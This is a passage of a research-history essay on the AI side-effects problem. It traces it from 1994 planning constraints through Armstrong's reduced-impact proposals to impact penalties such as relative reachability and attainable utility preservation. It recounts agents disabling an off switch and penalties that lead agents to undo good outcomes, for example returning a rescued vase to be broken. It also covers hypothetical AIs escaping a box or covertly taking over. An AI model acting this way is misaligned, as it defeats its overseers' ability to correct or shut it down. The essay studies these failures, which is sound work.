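Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex with the command rm. Afterwards paper.tex will no longer be a file, so the function returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), meaning that the deletion breaks the constraint unless the file is on tape. It isn't, so the planner tries to find a repair.

| Repair | When it works | Whether it works for paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing | No, because the file exists |
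| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition, which the planner can make false beforehand | No, because rm deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | The planner can ensure that the condition returned by the violation function is false after the action | Yes, by copying the file to tape |
| Refuse | Always, since the planner can leave the action out and look for another | Yes, if there is another way to free the space |

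To evade the violation, the planner works backward through the deletion to find what must be true beforehand. Deleting a file from the disk doesn't put a copy on tape, so the copy must already be there. The planner makes this a new subgoal and adds an action to archive paper.tex before the deletion. Confrontation is more useful for a task like wiping a kitchen counter. Wiping dirties the floor only if the crumbs reach it, so a robot can keep the floor clean by catching them.

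The same procedure protects the vase if the designer writes dont-disturb(intact(x)). The vase is intact at the start, pushing the box along the direct route always breaks it, and this constraint has no alternative like a tape copy, so the planner has to choose the detour. The procedure would also protect the laptop that the robot pulled off a desk in an earlier example, provided the planner's model included the laptop and the cable.

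The check takes little computation. Each call to the violation function takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the length of the constraint. With 5 effects and 100 constraints of 4 terms each, the planner needs roughly 2,000 comparisons for each action it adds. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition.

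The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves fewer plans to explore, which may speed up the search, but the planner may also have to look much further for a safe plan, or the search may never end. The resulting plans are still safe, but the check may rule out other safe plans if the planner has not yet chosen which object an action will affect. Weld and Etzioni believed that correcting this would make the check take exponential time in the worst case.

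### Cleaning up too late

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then goes through the plan's actions, adds a cleanup goal for each mess they make, and drops any cleanup goal it can't find a way to achieve. It checks the cleanup actions the same way, because wiping the counter may dirty the floor.

This works well for compressed files. To print one, the agent uncompresses it, prints it and compresses it again. The approach fails for the vase if the designer uses a restore constraint, because the planner may choose the direct route in the first phase, which breaks the vase, and then have no way to mend it in the second. By definition, the plan should have used the detour, which would have left the vase intact.

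Weld and Etzioni saw this weakness. The planner could go back and revise the first phase, but might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal. They had not encountered the problem in the cases they investigated. They explained this by noting that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and they conjectured that a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals one after another without undoing earlier ones. Both reasons are sensible for drawers and compressed files, but an agent can't put back together a broken vase, the main example of a side effect in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

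Some changes are also a legitimate part of the task. Weld and Etzioni noted that making an omelet requires breaking some eggs, but the question is how many. They suggested a third constraint, min-consume, to minimize the use of valuable resources, but finding the plan that uses the least might again require examining every plan. They left this for later research.

### The assumptions

The method relies on several assumptions, most of them standard in classical planning:

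- The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state.
- Nothing changes except through the agent's actions.
- Each action is a single step with completely predictable effects.
- The description of each action lists every fact it changes, which avoids the ramification problem.
- Someone has written the constraints.

If the description of the steamroller omits its oil leak, the planner will not predict an oil slick, and no constraint on oil will prevent one. The definitions also depend on the agent being the only cause of change. The formula for restore compares two states of the world without regard to who caused the difference, so if a colleague uncompresses a file while the agent is working, the formula is false at the end even though the agent never touched the file.

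Weld and Etzioni considered how an agent might clean up other people's messes. They suggested adding an argument to each constraint to specify whether it applied to the agent, a particular person or everyone. But they noted that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo changes they want or tidy up while they are still working. Amodei and colleagues later raised a similar objection to penalizing distance from the initial state. So by 1994 planning researchers had identified one of the main difficulties in choosing a baseline.

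### Harms nobody wrote down

The constraint on deleting files protects even files that its author has never heard of, because f can stand for any file, but it protects nothing else. The agent could free space by turning off the system's error logs or shrinking a colleague's mailbox without violating it, so those would need constraints of their own. Weld and Etzioni's examples all name what needs protection, such as unarchived files or read permissions. The 2016 paper called for protection that did not depend on such a list.

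The 1994 paper's language was arguably general enough to do without the list. Weld and Etzioni mention that a constraint can forbid the agent from changing whether a predicate P is true of any object. A designer could write one restore constraint for each predicate and one for its negation. In a domain with 20 predicates, 40 short constraints would cover every fact about every object, and the agent would have to put back everything the goal didn't require it to change.

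This would closely resemble the "fluent-preserving" plans that Klassen and colleagues introduced in 2022, which change as few facts outside the goal as possible. Both approaches require a plan with no such changes if one exists. Otherwise, Klassen and colleagues minimize the number of changes, whereas the 1994 planner drops cleanup goals one at a time. But Weld and Etzioni never proposed using restore this way, and their two-phase planner could still break the vase. Blanket dont-disturb constraints would be useless, because they would override the goal and forbid the robot to move the box.

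The paper's questions are therefore closer to the 2016 problem than its answers are. Weld and Etzioni first asked how to formalize the "rich, but informal" notion of harm. A complete answer would let a designer state in general terms what an agent must not damage, so it would probably solve the side effects problem as well. Their technical results answer the narrower question of how a planner can obey constraints that someone has already written. They did not claim to have found the right way to formalize the first law, and described their main contribution as a call for more research.

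### A place under "Related Efforts"

Amodei and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni near the end of their paper, in a section called "Related Efforts", but not in the section on side effects. The citation appears among other calls for work on safety, next to a 2015 open letter on research priorities for AI. They write that the 1994 paper proposes looking for ways to formalize Asimov's first law and "focuses mainly on classical planning".

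This classification is defensible for a paper with "a call to arms" in its title. But the description leaves out the pothole, the deleted files and both constraints, so it gives readers interested in side effects little reason to look the paper up. The citation would have fitted better in the section on side effects, which cites a survey of transfer learning and two papers on empowerment that are much further from the subject. It does show that the 2016 authors knew of the paper. Perhaps they thought its assumptions made it irrelevant to learning agents, but they don't say so.

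### Planning after 1994

At least one later paper, Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (2002), answered the call directly. It dealt with adjustable autonomy, in which an agent decides when to act by itself and when to leave a decision to a person. Pynadath and Tambe argued that people who deal with such agents want safety guarantees, possibly beyond those provided by the policy the agent computes as best.

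Pynadath and Tambe relaxed one of the 1994 assumptions by using Markov decision processes (MDPs), which allow actions to have uncertain outcomes. They introduced four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behavior, and modified the standard algorithms for finding the best policy so that the agent would obey them. They proved their algorithm correct and reported results from a real deployment. Their work brought the 1994 idea into the mathematical model used in reinforcement learning 14 years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but it covered only the enforcement of explicit constraints, much as in a constrained MDP. An agent that manages someone's calendar could follow a rule against canceling meetings without permission and still cause trouble that no rule covered.

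Planning researchers also developed general ways to state what a plan must avoid. PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems to a program. Its third version, PDDL3, from the mid-2000s, includes trajectory constraints, which use temporal logic to restrict the whole sequence of states a plan passes through, not just the last one. For example, a designer can require a condition to hold at every step or one event to come before another.

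A simpler form is the avoid condition, a formula φ that must be false throughout the plan. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, describe it as a natural way to rule out dangerous or highly undesirable behavior. The obvious method is to discard any state in which φ is true, but the planner may still waste time on states from which φ has become inevitable. For example, a robot on a narrow ledge may not have fallen yet but have no way back. Steinmetz and colleagues showed how a planner can learn from its search which states lead unavoidably to φ, and use simplified versions of the problem to recognize them. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than discarding only the states where φ is true or translating the constraint into an ordinary planning problem.

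A dont-disturb constraint matches the idea of a side effect more closely than an avoid condition does. A side effect is a change, whereas an avoid condition rules out a state, whether or not the agent caused it. Suppose φ is "some vase is broken" and one vase in the room is already in pieces. Every plan violates the condition from the start, so the planner cannot return one. A dont-disturb constraint would protect only the intact vases. A designer can get the same result with avoid conditions by naming each intact vase in φ, but then has to list the objects again. Trajectory constraints let people express more kinds of prohibitions to planners, but someone still had to write them.

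### Whether this was a literature

The problem had arguably been studied well before 2016. In their 1994 paper, Weld and Etzioni noted that Robert Wilensky and, at greater length, Marc Luria had discussed something like dont-disturb as a form of goal conflict, and that Kristian Hammond and others had briefly described "clean up plans" in 1992. Pynadath and Tambe later replied to the 1994 paper and cited Diana Gordon's 2000 journal article, "Asimovian adaptive agents". Together with PDDL3 and the research on avoid conditions, these make up roughly three decades of work on keeping plans from causing harm.

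However, most of this work on avoid conditions is about how to enforce a given prohibition efficiently. Researchers compared methods and improved on one another's results, but few seem to have pursued Weld and Etzioni's first question of what the prohibitions should be. The 1994 paper seems to have led to little direct follow-up compared with the work on wireheading, for which several researchers had proposed competing remedies within a few years.

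The way planning researchers returned to side effects also suggests that no community had formed around the problem. Klassen and colleagues wrote that their 2022 paper "introduces and frames this important problem" for symbolic planning, which was Weld and Etzioni's field. They review six planning papers with some connection to side effects on other agents, all from 2017 or later, and their discussion of related work doesn't mention Weld and Etzioni. In a position paper the same year, 28 years after Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise urged planning researchers to work on goals that leave things out and to build safety benchmarks like those already available in reinforcement learning. Researchers who know a field well would have been much less likely to overlook an active literature than an old paper.

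The 1994 paper stated the problem of side effects, but no research community had taken it up by 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could not simply have borrowed a solution from planning, because planners had methods for obeying a prohibition but no general method for deciding what to prohibit. Weld was still raising that difficulty in a later talk on household robots, reported in I-Connect007's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns*. He warned that a robot told to do whatever it takes to keep a house from getting messy might decide to lock out the cat or the owner.

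## The case that it came from writing on reduced-impact AI

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni asked what an ordinary planner should leave alone. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked something similar about a superintelligent machine in early 2012. He was writing on LessWrong, a forum with many posts on alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to act as people want. His post is the only earlier statement of the problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites in its section on side effects. One can therefore argue that the 2016 paper did translate an existing problem, but from alignment writing rather than from planning or operations research.

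### A master AI and its disciple

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) starts with an AI that makes paperclips and would fill the universe with them if it went out of control. The most useful thing to know about such an AI is its goal. But if an AI has reduced impact, Armstrong argues, knowing its goal isn't particularly important, and the world would not be very different without the AI.

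To compare the two worlds, he imagined a master AI whose only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the disciple. The code travels along a wire, where a random event X nearly always lets it through (X = 1) but occasionally erases it (X = 0), leaving no disciple. The master predicts the future in both cases and chooses the code with the highest utility minus penalty. Its utility rises with each paperclip up to 1,000 and then stays constant. The penalty measures how much the two predictions differ.

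Comparing the probability of every possible world fails, because each world either contains an active disciple or doesn't. Even a harmless disciple would get nearly the maximum penalty. Armstrong suggested grouping worlds by a huge number of measurements, such as each country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the pesticide used on strawberries. The penalty is then

Σ |P(W | X = 1) − P(W | X = 0)|, summed over all groups of similar worlds W

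Suppose the only measurement is whether the price of steel is high, which has a 50 per cent probability without a disciple. A modest disciple has a 95 per cent chance of making its 1,000 paperclips and raises that probability to 50.1 per cent. Another disciple seizes the world's steel, which makes the paperclips certain but raises the probability to 99 per cent. If 1,000 paperclips are worth 1, the modest disciple scores 0.95 − 0.002 = 0.948 after the penalty, and the other scores 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. Without the cap on utility, the second disciple could make enough extra paperclips to outweigh its penalty.

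The method doesn't require anyone to care about what is measured, such as strawberry pesticide. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of the measurements, so the designer doesn't have to foresee what it would do. This comes closer than the constraints on Weld and Etzioni's planner to meeting the condition in "Concrete Problems" that nobody should have to list everything the robot must leave alone.

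Armstrong acknowledged that the AI might take over while keeping GDP steady, or interfere with the instruments that measured GDP. He also set aside the social effects of successfully running the first such AI, which might be large even if the AI did very little. He sketched other measures, including one based on how important different facts are. The name of the next US president is normally more important than an obscure way of hacking the human mind with lights and sounds, but the reverse would probably be true if an AI were about to take over.

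### Hurricanes in the comments

One commenter, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought that hugely penalizing an AI for changing the world was an obvious way to make it exert a lot of power. Suppose an AI answers a mathematical question, and the answer makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To keep the world on its original course, the AI breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

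The main defense came from someone the other commenters call Paul, very probably Paul Christiano. Armstrong thanks Christiano at the top of the post, and Christiano later co-wrote "Concrete Problems". Paul replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its utility lies between 0 and 1, it will not choose a plan with a penalty above 1 when a modest plan has a positive score.

He also argued that the penalty should depend on what the AI can predict. Suppose a hurricane occurs if an odd number of 1,000 small events happen, each with an independent 1 per cent chance. A sneeze that reverses the outcome changes the hurricane's probability by only 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so the AI has almost nothing to correct.

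This doesn't help with large effects that the AI can foresee. Another commenter, Wedrifid, imagined an answer that amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new energy source. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would reveal how significant the answer was.

Paul's more limited proposal counted only effects outside a sealed box during the next hour. After 30 minutes, the operators would destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they would read after the hour ended. The other side replied that the safety then came from the time limit and from destroying the computer, not from a measure of impact. Paul called the scheme a formalization of "stay in the box" and doubted that a more general measure was possible. If Paul was Christiano, one of the 2016 authors had argued about this problem in detail four years earlier and was skeptical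 of a general solution.

Another commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed a much simpler test in Conway's Game of Life. The disciple would control a 5-by-5 block of cells, and the master would run the game with and without it and compare the results. SafeLife later used the same game and a similar comparison. A toy experiment had therefore already been proposed in 2012, although not in Armstrong's own text.

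### The later paper

Armstrong kept working on the idea. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013), he built an unrealistic example and asked readers to find its flaws. Nine months later, *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013) described the approach as still incomplete. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, then wrote up the ideas in a paper whose title page gives the year as 2015. They define the AI's objective as

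U = u − μR

where u is the utility from the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The utility has an upper limit and the penalty does not. The baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on.

The paper explicitly states the condition that was mostly implicit in 2012. Armstrong and Levinstein explain that designers could keep adding instructions not to kill people, imprison them or reduce their happiness, but would need more instructions as the AI became more powerful. A general limit on impact is meant to replace this list, because people "cannot successfully define ahead of time" which impacts would be negative. The vases, sockets and walls in the 2016 paper are examples of the same difficulty.

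Their first measure of R again groups worlds by measurements, possibly billions of them, but uses the largest difference in probability for any one group instead of the sum. This can miss a takeover. Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no measurements, each equally likely to go either way, and the AI fixes ten of them. The largest difference is about 1 in a million, because even the likeliest group has a probability of only 1 in 2²⁰. The sum of the differences, used in the 2012 version, is 1.998, close to its maximum of 2, so that version works much better in this example. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their measure might also work.

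Another measure treats an AI's impact as low if its effects are hard to detect. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had little impact. The measure is how much of the future an ideal observer would have to examine before the odds that the AI had been on, or that it had not, exceeded 10 to 1. An AI that transformed the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. The formula uses the size of this sample as the penalty R, which is backwards, because an AI that was harder to detect would get a larger penalty. Taking the inverse would fix this.

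A low-impact AI may also be useless. Designers could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI starts to do its task. But they don't know how fast to lower it, and the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

For tasks that need a large impact, such as aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. Each expects the laser to miss without the other coordinate, so it can give the correct answer and still count as having a low impact. When Armstrong (2017) announced the paper in a forum post, Vanessa Kosoy commented that a formal model of the laser and the asteroid would let a safe mathematical program solve the problem anyway, and that asking for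 the "correct" coordinate could be dangerous if the AI had to work out the physics itself.

### Other informal sources

"Concrete Problems" also says that writing by Steinhardt and Christiano, two of its authors, inspired parts of the paper. There is little sign that the section on side effects was one of those parts.

Like the 2016 paper, Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) addresses other AI researchers. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, hoped to encourage them to set out their own views on risk. Side effects are not among the essay's main headings, which are ordinary engineering, extraordinary engineering, and long-term goals with near-term research. Amodei and colleagues cite it for the broader point that designers in almost any engineering discipline can produce systems that do unexpected harm.

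The 2016 paper cites Christiano's whole series of online essays, *AI Control*. It singles out only one of them, the essay behind its section on scalable oversight. Christiano's clearest link to side effects before 2016 is therefore the help he gave Armstrong.

In a forum comment on side effects, Roland Pihlakas claimed that he had published texts on reversibility ten years earlier, in which an AI's primary goal was to keep its future options open and all tasks were secondary. The texts would be a close precedent if they predate 2016 and match his description, but his own later comment is weak evidence that they do.

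There is better evidence from robotics. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007), in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, argued that a robot can identify safe behavior by working out which of its actions are reversible. They tested this on a real robot. Once they added proximity sensors to its model of reversibility, it began to avoid obstacles simply because it was avoiding irreversible actions. This resembles the experiment with vases that Amodei and colleagues proposed nine years later, but they don't cite the robotics paper in their discussion of side effects.

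### What changed between 2012 and 2016

| | Armstrong's 2012 post | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A superintelligent AI that writes the code of another | A reinforcement learning agent, such as a cleaning robot |
| Typical harm | A universe full of paperclips | A broken vase |
| Baseline | The disciple's code is erased | The agent follows a passive policy |
| Measure | Difference between predictions about groups of similar worlds | Distance between states or distributions of states, left undefined |
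| Experiments | None, apart from a commenter's Game of Life proposal | Moving a block past randomly placed vases |
| Audience | Forum readers who might know suitable mathematics | Machine learning researchers |

Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a policy π_null, in which a robot might stand still. This is almost the same as Armstrong's central comparison, and replacing his "X = 0" with "π_null" turns most of his proposal into theirs. They cite his post, and one of them had helped with it, though they could have thought of the idea independently, since a penalty for change seemed natural to them.

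The change of setting created a new difficulty. A robot that is already carrying a heavy box may drop it if the robot stands still, so standing still is a poor baseline. Armstrong's baseline avoids this because his comparison begins before the disciple exists. But in the later version, the engineers would notice that the AI had failed to start and would probably try again, so the baseline world might soon contain an AI too.

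The two problems also differ in how much harm matters. Armstrong would count a paperclip maker that broke a vase but stopped at 1,000 paperclips as a success, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats the broken vase as a side effect to avoid. A penalty sensitive enough to prevent a takeover might still ignore ordinary breakages, so a solution to the 2012 problem would not necessarily solve the 2016 one. A designer could add the position and condition of each object in the office to the measurements, but would then be listing objects again.

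Moving the problem into reinforcement learning let researchers test proposals on existing agents. Amodei and colleagues also added the idea of a learned, reusable penalty and suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. They proposed making the agent uncertain about its reward and having it initially assume that a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left out most of what Armstrong and his commenters had argued about, including the butterfly effect, grouping worlds by measurements, and how a low-impact AI could do anything useful. Some of this matters little for a robot in one room, but other objections still apply. Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated page on a site about alignment, describes an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths constant, because more people would have died of cancer if it had done nothing.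 Similarly, a robot compared with π_null, a policy of standing still, might earn its reward for mending a leaking pipe and then wet the floor again, because the floor would have been wet under that policy.

The page also questions whether anyone can define low impact without deciding what is good or bad. For example, people would want patients to notice that they are cured, but would not want the cure to spread through the biosphere. Krakovna later made a similar point in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that an impact measure that ignored human values probably could not be useful. If so, general measures alone could not provide what the 2012 and 2016 versions required.

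### The audience and the direction of ideas

There was good reason in 2016 to restate the problem for machine learning researchers. Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. A paper about a superintelligence writing another AI's code would probably not have persuaded them. Olah described the 2016 paper's aim as grounding concerns about AI "in real machine learning research", which is close to saying that it translated existing concerns into the field's terms.

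"Concrete Problems" does acknowledge the alignment writers, in a paragraph on what it calls the "Futurist Community". The paragraph cites other work by Armstrong, including *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). It also says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had studied some of the paper's topics more philosophically. The examples it gives include wireheading and counterfactual reasoning but not low impact.

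Before 2016, ideas about side effects seem to have moved mainly from alignment writing to machine learning. Armstrong and Levinstein cite 13 works, none of them about constrained MDPs or planning, and they don't cite "Concrete Problems." They apparently arrived at the problem without the 1994 paper.

### A post that asked for help

An obvious objection to calling this a translation is that the problem was still new in 2012 and not yet well established after four years of occasional follow-ups. Armstrong published his post "mainly to get help" and asked whether anyone knew of existing mathematical or computational tools for making his ideas rigorous, which people don't usually ask about an established problem. The replies offered objections and some useful mathematics, but nobody pointed to an established field that already measured impact.

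Other people did notice the post. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research guide linked to it in November 2014, Levinstein joined the project, and commenters had argued in detail over whether the penalty would work. This was the start of a research community, but a much smaller one than the group working on wireheading. The idea of penalizing an AI's impact came before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which restated an unfinished proposal by one researcher and a few collaborators and applied it to much smaller harms than he had in mind.

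## What later methods borrowed and what they had to invent

In 2016 Armstrong's proposal was unfinished, but constrained optimization, planning and safe exploration were mature subjects. If the side effects problem were an old problem from one of those subjects, existing tools should have solved it with little change. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested several ways to discourage side effects, and over the next few years researchers built and tested some of them. Their results are good evidence about whether the paper restated a problem from a mature field, but weaker evidence about whether it restated one from earlier alignment writing, since a problem still unsolved there would have needed new tools anyway.

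### Distance from the starting state

The simplest proposal was to penalize distance from the initial state, which Amodei and colleagues expected would make an agent resist every change. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind tested more refined penalties of this kind in a grid world modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

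An agent with no penalty usually left the dish of sushi alone and scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 means taking the dish. Two penalties that compared the present state with the starting state lowered the score to 0. They were meant to prevent interference, but they led the agent to take the dish to stop the person from eating it.

The comparison with the starting state came from safe exploration. It works if nothing else in the environment changes, but in an office, other people are always changing things.

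### Comparison with a passive agent

The second proposal was to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened under a passive policy. To study this, Krakovna and colleagues divided the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately, a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

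If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the sushi problem disappears. The person would have eaten the dish anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This is essentially Armstrong's comparison of a world with the AI and one without it.

But the baseline causes a different failure when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another grid world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on to break. Arbital's thought experiment about a cancer cure described the same flaw, but here a real learning algorithm produced it. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 on this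 task, so the harm again came from the penalty.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward for doing so, and would be penalized again for putting the vase back, because that is a new change. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline in a later version of their paper.

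The stepwise baseline also needed a fix, because it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Just after the action the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. The solution is to run two simulations, one starting after the action and the other after a step of inaction, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later times, giving less weight to distant ones.

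None of this settles Amodei and colleagues' objection that stopping may be dangerous when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so an inaction baseline would not penalize it for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but choosing it requires knowing that the task is driving.

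### Empowerment

Amodei and colleagues hoped that penalizing empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine its future state, might limit the agent's potential for damage. For instance, a cleaning robot should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. But they saw that the measure did not track damage. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about, so a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit.

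Rewarding empowerment instead would discourage many irreversible side effects, since an agent that breaks things usually loses options. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would also interfere with other people to keep its options open. They considered penalizing only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline, but found that an agent can do damage without losing empowerment. Suppose an agent destroys the sushi and puts a vase in its place. If it could reach eight states before and can reach eight different ones afterwards, its empowerment is 3 bits both times, so the penalty is zero.

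Empowerment was the most developed measure the 2016 paper borrowed. It had a precise definition and working approximations, but neither maximizing nor minimizing it gave the right behavior, because it measures how many options an agent has regardless of what those options are.

### Relative reachability

Safe exploration offered a measure that does depend on particular states. The reachability of state y from state x is

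R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᵣᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γᵣ is 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. A penalty of 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ) then measures how hard it has become to return to the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues tried this borrowed measure on the box-pushing environment from AI Safety Gridworlds. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it, but the agent cannot restore the exact starting position because it ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent chose the shorter path with every baseline. Likewise, once the agent breaks one vase, the original state is unreachable, so breaking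 ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty.

Relative reachability is the replacement they devised. It considers every state s in the set of states S and averages the reachability that the agent has lost:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

Pushing the box into the corner incurs a larger penalty than pushing it to the right, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. The table shows the results for relative reachability with a discount factor below 1.

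| Baseline | Origin | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Box near a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Borrowed from safe exploration | Takes the dish | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Never having acted | Borrowed from Armstrong's proposal and the 2016 paper | Succeeds | Puts the vase back | Succeeds |
| Doing nothing for one step | New in 2019 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The measure can give an agent little reason to avoid further damage once it has done a lot. Suppose a room has ten vases, the states record only which ones are whole, and γᵣ is 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach them all. Breaking one vase leaves 512 reachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves one, for a penalty of 0.999. The measure distinguishes these two cases, but with a stepwise baseline the penalty for breaking the tenth vase is only 1/1,024,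 so an agent that has broken nine has hardly any reason to spare the last.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about them and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help with the tenth vase, but it would also make the measure depend on human preferences, which a general measure was meant to avoid.

Krakovna and colleagues also explain why they used a penalty instead of the constraints common in safe exploration. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid it from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. Weld and Etzioni had used the same example in 1994, but Krakovna and colleagues don't cite them.

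### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* starts from the idea that a designer who notices a mistake can correct the reward function, but the correction is useless if the agent has already broken something needed for the correct goal. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue that goal. It doesn't know what the goal is, but the same damage tends to interfere with many goals. For example, spilled paint interferes with any goal that involves a clean factory floor.

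The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a now and pursued Rᵢ from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This is attainable utility preservation. The numerator is the total change in what the agent could achieve. The denominator keeps the penalty independent of the units of reward, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

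In the earlier example, the route through the vase was worth about 0.904 and the detour about 0.886. Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the vase upright and standing by the window, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0, so the penalty is λ × 10/20. Because the vase breaks at the fifth step, the penalty is about 0.476λ after discounting. If we ignore any small penalties for ordinary steps, the robot prefers the detour once λ exceeds 0.038.

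One of those goals names the vase, so this example relies on the kind of list that the 2016 problem rules out. But Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough to produce careful behavior in their grid worlds. This suggests that the values of different goals are strongly correlated, since otherwise a designer would have to draw an enormous number of functions before finding one that happened to penalize side effects. The result also comes closer than any of the borrowed methods to the goal set out in the 2016 paper, at least in a very small world.

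Random goals also handle the ten vases poorly, because they count the last breakage far more than the first. Suppose each goal assigns every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the agent can settle in the best state it can reach. With n reachable states, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Breaking the first vase lowers that average by about 0.001, and breaking the last lowers it by about 0.167. Relative reachability does the opposite, penalizing the first breakage most, and neither pattern resembles how people value vases.

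The methods also differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in either direction. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent about to be shut down. Disabling its off switch would let the agent achieve more than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in tests with the baseline of never having acted. With both measures, agents disabled the switch when only losses counted and left it alone when all changes counted. But counting all changes also discourages improvements people would welcome.

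Most parts of attainable utility preservation were standard. Reinforcement learning already had Q-functions and algorithms for learning them, and relative reachability is a special case of it with one auxiliary goal for each state. The stepwise baseline and the use of arbitrary goals to measure damage were new. These two parts determine what counts as a side effect, so without them there was no suitable objective for the borrowed algorithms to optimize.

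### The 2020 SafeLife experiment

At first, neither measure was practical outside tiny environments. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. That means about a million pairs for the ten vases and at least a billion billion for a board with billions of states. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, the grid game in which green patterns earn no points but are easily disturbed.

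They used only one auxiliary reward function. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, learned to reduce what the agent saw to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning to obtain it, then 3.9 million more training on the real task with the penalty applied. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without any penalty, and with one that received a simple penalty for cells that differed from their initial values.

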